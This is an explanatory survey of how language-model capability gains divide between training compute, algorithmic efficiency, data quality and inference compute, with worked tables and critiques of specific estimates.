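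Researchers also disagree about the Transformer's importance. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated that it provided a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about 20 percent of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. However, they gave a single estimate for all scales of training.

### The same models with two rates of progress

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods, but whose training compute grows as fast as it did for notable models. The efficiency of the series improves by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. But the series is always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so measured progress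 is zero under that comparison.

Suppose the gain over an LSTM starts at 100:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,151 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 1,151 times as much compute to match the last model. But nobody has invented anything during the five years, and a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing as the measured number grows. For anyone training at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods have improved about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

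Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that the often-quoted halving time of eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected scaling rule, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a 10-fold efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He leaves out methods for handling long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

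A commenter on Byrnes's article raised a good objection. Ho and colleagues' data include many Transformers from different years, trained with different amounts of compute. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, fitting the equation should have shown no progress among them. Ho and colleagues saw no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared. But their preferred equation uses the same exponents for every design, so a steeper curve could still appear in the fit as steady progress over time. Refitting their data with separate exponents for LSTMs and Transformers would be a more direct test than extrapolating from tiny models.

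### Separating the data from the model

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of this progress comes from better training data, a simpler explanation that researchers have overlooked. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay experts to write examples, and Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each.

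Millidge acknowledges that this is an impression from experience, without detailed evidence. Qwen3's data set was also larger, so his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one publicly documented model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb contains text that a trained classifier selected to improve a model's performance.

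The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipes and data with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

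| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both together, as measured | About 15 | 1.57 |

The measured combined gain is only about a third of the product of the two separate gains, the same pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found for model parts. The experimenters describe the data and recipe gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the compute savings multiply.

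The score also depends on the test. The Pile was released after OpenWebText but did worse in this experiment. Its scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Millidge makes the same point about Llama 2, which may well be better than Qwen3 on old forum posts and internet spam. When researchers credit "better data" with a gain, they are partly measuring how closely the data resembles the benchmark.

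### Why small experiments may mislead

Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP are unlikely to show the value of many advances in model design. The experimenters argue that these advances mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and preventing memory from running out. They also used the same tokeniser and moderate text length throughout, so their results exclude improvements in both.

Mixture-of-experts designs may be the clearest example. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP and tests this with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. That model slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same trillion tokens using about seven times as much compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*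 cites this and another study as evidence that the gain keeps growing with compute. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000, although that total covers progress only up to 2023, and the best of these designs came later.

The benefit of strict data filtering may instead shrink as compute grows. A small model can learn only a little, so the choice of text matters a great deal. A large training run needs so much text that the model has to train on a heavily filtered dataset repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that, for models trained on images and captions, a filter that kept about 10 percent of the data helped at low compute, but the advantage faded as compute grew and eventually reversed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models with limited data and enough compute can do best with no filtering.

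Some gains from data may not fade. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a well-balanced model needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion, so the experiment captured almost none of the benefit of later collections being larger. Training a model on 14 trillion tokens would take about 1,500 passes through OpenWebText, so at that scale the newer collections could provide far more than a 12-fold gain. The filtering studies also cover only the selection of existing text, so they can't show how much a large model gains from new material written by experts or other models.

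The best evidence at a somewhat larger scale is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of data sets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web data sets were within 3-fold of one another in efficiency. The group that ran the comparison claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new data set.

### Data or scale?

The two explanations fit different estimates. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, mainly Wikipedia. Byrnes points out that training on mathematics problems or carefully chosen educational pages does little to help a model predict Wikipedia. Better data therefore can't easily explain a 22,000-fold gain. The Transformer's growing advantage more plausibly explains much of it, though the size of that advantage at 2023 scale remains a guess.

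Data is the stronger candidate for explaining the faster rates since 2023. Those estimates use benchmark scores, which respond directly to training on similar tasks. They compare only Transformers, so the architecture's advantage over LSTMs can't explain the differences in efficiency. In his Epoch AI review, Anson Ho adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't explain. He also notes that at 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs aren't very different.

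Still, nobody has shown that data accounts for all of those faster rates. The 2026 experiment found that data and recipes together contributed a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, but it covered public web text, not the expert-written and synthetic material that Millidge considers decisive. Ho isn't convinced that data fully explains the faster rates either, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress.

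Even a direct comparison of strong models may not show whether better methods or different data explain the result. A commenter on Byrnes's article pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of openly released models from 2023 but matched them on a test of common sense. The commenter saw this as evidence of better methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Since DeepMind never trained Gopher on the other models' data, either explanation could be right.

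Data and algorithms are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because practice tasks in mathematics or programming and the training method that learns from them are useless without each other. Millidge adds that the method began to work partly because better pre-training had produced models that sometimes solved the tasks and so had successes to learn from. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale, since small models succeed too rarely and stop improving earlier, but it knows of no experiment that has measured how the gain changes with compute.

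## How much of the gain in capability came from compute and how much from efficiency?

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate at about 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. As far as outsiders can tell, training compute for the largest language models grew about 5-fold a year throughout, so it doesn't explain the speed-up. Published estimates of compute's share of the total gain, however, range from a little over half to about 95 percent.

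### Two rates of progress

Each rate is the slope of a straight line through models that set a new record. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 126.2 points, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 137.6. The line for reasoning models runs from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, at 136.6, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.5. The reasoning line also starts higher, at 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on 12 September 2024. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

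The date and size of the speed-up depend on the data. In an earlier analysis of scores going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models came out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, including the ECI. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data on earlier models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because they can check answers automatically. Progress on other kinds of task may have sped up less.

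### Dividing the credit

When two causes strengthen each other, the credit each gets depends on which one is counted first. A Shapley decomposition, a technique from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's credit over every possible order.

Suppose an old model scores 20 on a test. With more compute it would score 40, with better methods 30, and with both 70.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
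|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 (from 20 to 40) | 30 (from 40 to 70) |
| Methods first | 40 (from 30 to 70) | 10 (from 20 to 30) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The attribution technique assigns 60 percent of the 50-point gain to compute and 40 percent to methods. But 20 of those points appear only when the developer has both. The technique splits these equally between compute and methods, although no evidence supports an equal split over any other.

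In their 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues applied this to the predictions of their fitted equation. Adding their figures for model size and data gives compute's share, and adding those for parameter efficiency and data efficiency gives the share of better methods:

| Models compared | Compute | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
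| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

In the equation, the efficiency of a model's methods depends only on its release date, so two models released close together can differ little in efficiency. GPT-2 came a year after the Transformer it is compared with and used far more compute, so nearly all of the gain is attributed to compute. Better methods account for a smaller share of the gain in later models, which Ho and colleagues attribute mainly to faster spending on compute rather than slower research. Any error in the equation also affects these shares. If the equation overstates the effect of compute, as Whitfill's objection about selection bias suggests it might, it overstates compute's share too.

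The same paper also gives a simpler estimate, in which compute grew roughly a million-fold and efficiency 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth, a smaller share than in any of the Shapley comparisons above. This estimate divides the growth in effective compute along an average trend, while the Shapley comparisons divide the improvement in predictions from one particular model to another.

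### A regression on 809 models

The strongest claim for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open models from a public leaderboard. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and calculated training compute as 6ND. To see whether some companies have better methods than others, they fitted this equation:

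log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which accounts for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term measures each company's own advantage. The remainder covers effects specific to a single model.

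The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88 factors of ten, so shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5-fold a year. However, the regression finds that all of this progress came between the first and middle periods.

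To study the frontier, the team compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Compute, nearly 5,000 times as much | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

On these figures, compute accounts for more than 100 percent of the improvement. The paper's headline claim is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, based on shares of 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. Those are shares of each model's score, not of the improvement between them.

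### Guessed compute and miscounted parameters

The 5,000-fold increase is doubtful because it assumes that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a figure based on a website's guesses about the model's size and data. Epoch AI's estimate is about a sixtieth of that, and the highest of the other estimates, 6 × 10²⁶, is less than a sixth.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain, and repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scores 73.2 percent. Compute is still the largest source of improvement in the repeated analysis, but the numbers in the published table are inconsistent. The four contributions add up to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5, and the scores imply a gain of 1.8.

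The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks wrong. The team lists 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for all of the model's 671 billion parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly an eighteenth as much. Applying the regression's value for compute to the different figures gives very different shares:

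| Best model and compute figure | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues | 5,000-fold | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, highest other estimate | 760-fold | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI | 80-fold | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 80-fold | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, parameters in use | 4-fold | 26% |

These recalculations are rough. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, so that row is partly circular. If the team overstated the compute of its best models, the regression probably also understates the effect of compute, and corrected data would somewhat raise the lower estimates of compute's share. Still, the claim that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier depends on a few compute figures, and one of them is almost certainly too high by a large factor.

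The estimated efficiency gain depends just as much on which models are included. For the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, so the formula that gives a shared gain of 7.5-fold for the full sample gives about 50-fold. For the 61 smaller models, it gives 1.7-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. They repeated the main analysis on one other benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems. There, compute's share was 75 percent for the first model and 73 percent for the last, and shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute.

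### The reverse picture for small models

Better methods matter more among smaller models. Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP, was the first model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and Nvidia's own advantage added 0.8, together offsetting the 1.4 lost by using less compute. When small developers are included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

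Distillation explains much of the 50-fold saving. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that training. The saving is real for a company that already owns the larger model, but a developer starting from scratch couldn't have matched it.

The team also estimates that Microsoft gets 61 times as much from its compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much, the lowest of the ten companies. DeepSeek's low rank may be another result of counting parameters that its models don't use. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so some of that spread comes from fine-tuning rather than the original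 training.

### What the efficiency rate implies

A simpler way to divide the credit is to compare growth rates. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows g-fold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is:

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g)

Compute and efficiency account for equal shares of the gain when g is 5. Published estimates of g fall both above and below 5, so we can't tell from them which factor contributed more.

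| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Compute's share, if compute grows 5-fold | Compute's share, if compute grows 1.55-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 7.9 | 78% | 49% |
| 3 | 15 | 59% | 29% |
| 6 | 30 | 47% | 20% |
| 10 | 50 | 41% | 16% |
| 60 | 300 | 28% | 10% |

The figure of 1.57 comes from the 2026 experiment with public text collections and published model recipes. Under the older estimates for language and vision, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools with others, compute would account for a little over 60 percent of the gain in capability.

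The last column instead covers the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of which used less than three times its training compute. At that rate, compute grew at most 1.55-fold a year, which accounts for less than half of the gain if efficiency improved more than about 1.6-fold a year. However, the highest efficiency rates measure catch-up progress and may overstate progress at the frontier.

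Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for efficiency, which gives 11.25, and round down. Their figure is lower than the 15-fold in the table because it tracks the total stock of hardware rather than the largest training runs. They call the estimate conservative and say the true rate could be much higher or lower.

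Compute's share of the growth in effective compute equals its share of the gain in capability only if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues allows a rough check. On its capability scale, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, and better methods add 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved, and compute accounts for just under half of it. But the 0.168 comes from three Llama families whose individual values differ widely, so this share is only a central estimate.

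In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured how much time language models save people at work. Over 500 consultants, analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8 percent, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 percent to better methods. With compute growing 5-fold a year, that split would imply that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year.

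The yearly effect is barely statistically significant, so the split is imprecise. The 6.3 percent also seems to come from comparing models by compute without holding the release date fixed. If so, it includes some of the benefit of newer methods, and compute's true share is lower.

### The gains of 2025

None of these splits fits 2025 well. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, 12.4 points above GPT-4.5, and very likely used less training compute. If so, better methods explain more than the whole gain. DeepSeek's case is cleaner because it built its reasoning model, R1, by further training the base version of V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. That 6.6-point gain is about a year's progress at the rate of non-reasoning models, and it took no new pre-training run.

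Most of these methods measure efficiency as a residual, the part of the gain that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. A residual includes the effects of every input that nobody measured. Reasoning models, for example, use much more inference compute than earlier models, and a two-way split between training compute and efficiency counts the resulting gains as efficiency. A jump in measured efficiency therefore doesn't show that research suddenly became much more productive.

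Epoch AI can't separate the causes either, because within a few months developers began to use more inference compute, put more reinforcement learning into post-training and train models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's division of models into reasoning and non-reasoning doesn't distinguish between these three changes.

### Why no unique split exists

Better data on training compute would narrow the range of estimates, but it wouldn't produce a single correct split between compute and efficiency. The growth-rate formula gives one answer only because it assumes that capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, with neither affecting the value of the other. If some improvements help more as compute grows, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the split depends on whether the gain from compute or the gain from efficiency is counted first.

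Suppose that in a small training run, a new design matches an old one given 10 times the compute, and that this advantage grows with compute, C, at the estimated rate of C^0.33. After compute has grown 1,000-fold, the advantage is about 100-fold. The total gain is about 1,000 × 100, or 100,000-fold.

| Order | Compute (factors of ten) | New design (factors of ten) | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
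| Compute first | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Design first | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Average (Shapley) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by compute. For a developer already at that limit, doubling the quality of the algorithms doesn't change capability, doubling compute doubles it, and doing both quadruples it. Compute then gets half the credit if it is doubled first, or all of it if the algorithms are improved first.

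The paper also suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because companies were scaling up compute. If so, some of the credit for those methods would belong to compute, but no decomposition of finished models can show how much.

The right order depends on the question. A company that already has the new design and is deciding whether to buy more chips should count the design first, because the extra compute will benefit from it. In the example, the thousandfold increase in compute is then worth four factors of ten. Someone who wants to know how far the old design would have got with today's compute should count compute first, which makes the same increase worth only three factors of ten.

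## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

In mathematics, programming and similar tasks, a model can often match one trained with ten times as much compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. However, extra inference compute helps little on questions far beyond the model's ability, and the developer pays for it with every answer but pays for training only once.

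### Ways to spend more on an answer

Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, so inference compute rises with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The simplest way to use more compute is a longer chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

A developer can also use best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers a question N times independently and a verifier, usually a second model trained to judge answers, picks the best. Where a computer can check answers exactly, for instance by running a program's tests, the model can keep trying until an answer passes.

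In search, the verifier scores each step of an unfinished answer, and the system continues from the most promising steps and abandons the others. Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, use more compute the longer they work, because every action and its result add tokens. Harder tasks often require more steps, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, so an agent may be unable to do them with little compute.

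### Exchange rates before reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much extra inference compute it would take to save training compute with models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10- to 100-fold | About 10-fold |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
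| Tasks with cheap checking and harmless failures | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on particular facts or on specific skills such as rhyming. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen savings as large as those in the last row only in coding problems and formal proofs.

Extra training compute can also replace inference compute. For most tasks, they expected that a developer could cut the compute per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much in training, for example by training a smaller model on more data. In either direction, the developer usually adds more of one kind of compute than it saves of the other.

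The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute can change with skill. In experiments with Hex, a board game, weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, while strong players needed only 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. When play was close to perfect, no amount of training could replace search. Villalobos and Atkinson warned against adding up the savings from different techniques, because the techniques often work in similar ways. They put the limit on combined savings at 100- to 1,000-fold.

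### When a small model could beat one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model that used extra inference compute with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Both models had the same total compute for training and inference.

Suppose the small model has N parameters and the large one M times as many, and both train on D tokens. Over its lifetime, the large model writes T tokens. Its total compute is M(6ND + 2NT). If the small model writes k times as many tokens, its total is 6ND + 2kNT. The two totals are equal when:

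k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/T

The M is there because each of the small model's tokens takes M times less compute. The rest of the formula is the compute saved in training, spread over all the tokens written in use. With M = 14, the three workloads that Snell and colleagues tested give very different allowances:

| Tokens the large model writes in use, as a multiple of training tokens | Tokens the small model can write for each one from the large model |
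|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Snell and colleagues tested the small model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty according to how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best way to use the extra compute at each level. The model did best on easy problems by revising one answer repeatedly, and on harder ones by mixing revisions with fresh attempts. With this approach, 64 samples could outperform best-of-N with 256.

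The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, especially when the workload was light. The large model was often better on hard problems or under a heavy workload. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest problems.

The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts, used the correct answers to sort the problems, and gave the large model no extra inference compute. They also assumed that a developer would enlarge the model without adding data, which isn't the best use of a larger training budget. On the other hand, models of the time were poor at correcting their own work, and the team had to fine-tune PaLM 2 to revise and check answers.

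### What reasoning training was worth

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, made long chains of thought much more productive. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

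The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the order of 10-fold on the hardest level of MATH and on a mock version of AIME. Estimates for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of around 10-fold. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

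These estimates are rough, and they may be too low because the curve's apparent gains from compute include some gains from OpenAI's improved methods. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b has the same problem. The gain also depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so a 10-fold increase in equivalent training compute isn't purely an improvement in efficiency. Part of it comes from longer answers, which take more inference compute.

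Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. Reasoning models barely beat the trend for other models on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that people also saw little improvement in personal writing and editing. Stories are hard to score automatically, which may explain some of these results but not all, because reasoning models did better on a test of open-ended idea generation. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the share of everyday work that benefits little could be well above 10 percent.

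### Better training or longer answers?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so researchers can partly separate the effect of its training from that of its longer answers. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the compute-equivalent gain to each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers also produced some of the gain credited to training.

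Toby Ord of the University of Oxford corrected for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below the line at its own answer length. That gap is the benefit of the training with length held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

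| Benchmark | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used roughly 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The analysis covers one pair of models and assumes that Anthropic built the newer one by further training the older. A straight-line fit also can't hold near 0 or 100 percent, which matters most for the mock AIME. Ord also tried curved lines and still found that training contributed the smaller share.

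Training and longer answers make each other more effective, so the share of credit each gets depends on which is counted first, as it does for compute and methods. Ord counts training first, at the old answer length. Counting length first would give training most of the credit, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the new training. Ord himself says in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the training unlocked the longer answers. His order is still the useful one for working out costs, because someone has to pay for the tokens no matter what made them productive.

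### Why every tenfold increase adds about the same

Benchmark scores often rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord finds this rate fairly common for tests that need a lot of reasoning, though some models level off earlier or improve more slowly.

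Repeated sampling can produce such a line. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance rises from near 0 to near 1 as k goes from well below 1/p to well above it. Suppose a test has 100 problems in five groups of 20, with success rates per attempt of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that a computer recognises any correct answer.

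| Attempts per problem | Expected number solved | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | |
| 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 100 | 35 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 7 |

Each tenfold increase in inference compute makes roughly one more group of problems solvable, until none are left on the test. Lengthening a single chain of thought could have a similar effect if some problems take dozens of steps and others tens of thousands, but this explanation is plausible, not established.

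A straight line on this scale means that the last points take far more tokens than the first. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a model that scores 20 percent with 1,000 tokens per answer needs 10,000 tokens to score 50 percent and 100,000 to score 80 percent. Because of attention, compute grows even faster than the token count when answers are very long.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says that steady gains require exponentially growing inputs for all kinds of compute scaling, including training. But a company can spread the cost of training over all its users, whereas using 30 times as many tokens makes every answer about 30 times as expensive to produce. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

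### Where the gains run out

The gains from more inference compute eventually level off. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 openly released models on four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. They let each model write a single answer of any length its design allowed and estimated the FLOP it used. Accuracy first rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off. This happened below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on school-level problems and MATH, but at much higher compute on the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond.

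Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could sometimes match models with over 30 billion by generating much longer answers, while still using less compute in total. Mixture-of-experts models did particularly well because they can generate more tokens for the same compute.

Prucs and colleagues conclude that extra inference compute can't overcome a model's basic limitations. Their evidence is indirect, since most points on their curves come from different models rather than one model with different inference budgets. On the easy tests, the curves flatten partly because scores are approaching 100 percent.

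They also found that 97 percent of the models they evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. A large part of the compute used for long reasoning therefore goes to failed attempts. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because models take longer on harder problems and also get them wrong more often.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Developers can raise the whole line by putting more compute into reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far this goes, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, tested it regularly on 1,000 problems they had held back, and described the share it solved, R, as an S-shaped function of reinforcement-learning compute, C:

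R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In one comparison, the team's preferred method had a B of about 2. With that value, a run reaches 90 percent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

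Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the remaining 50,000. Researchers had long used scaling laws to make such forecasts for pre-training, but they had lacked a reliable way to make them for reinforcement learning.

Training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 52 to 61 percent. This made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had made its other improvements.

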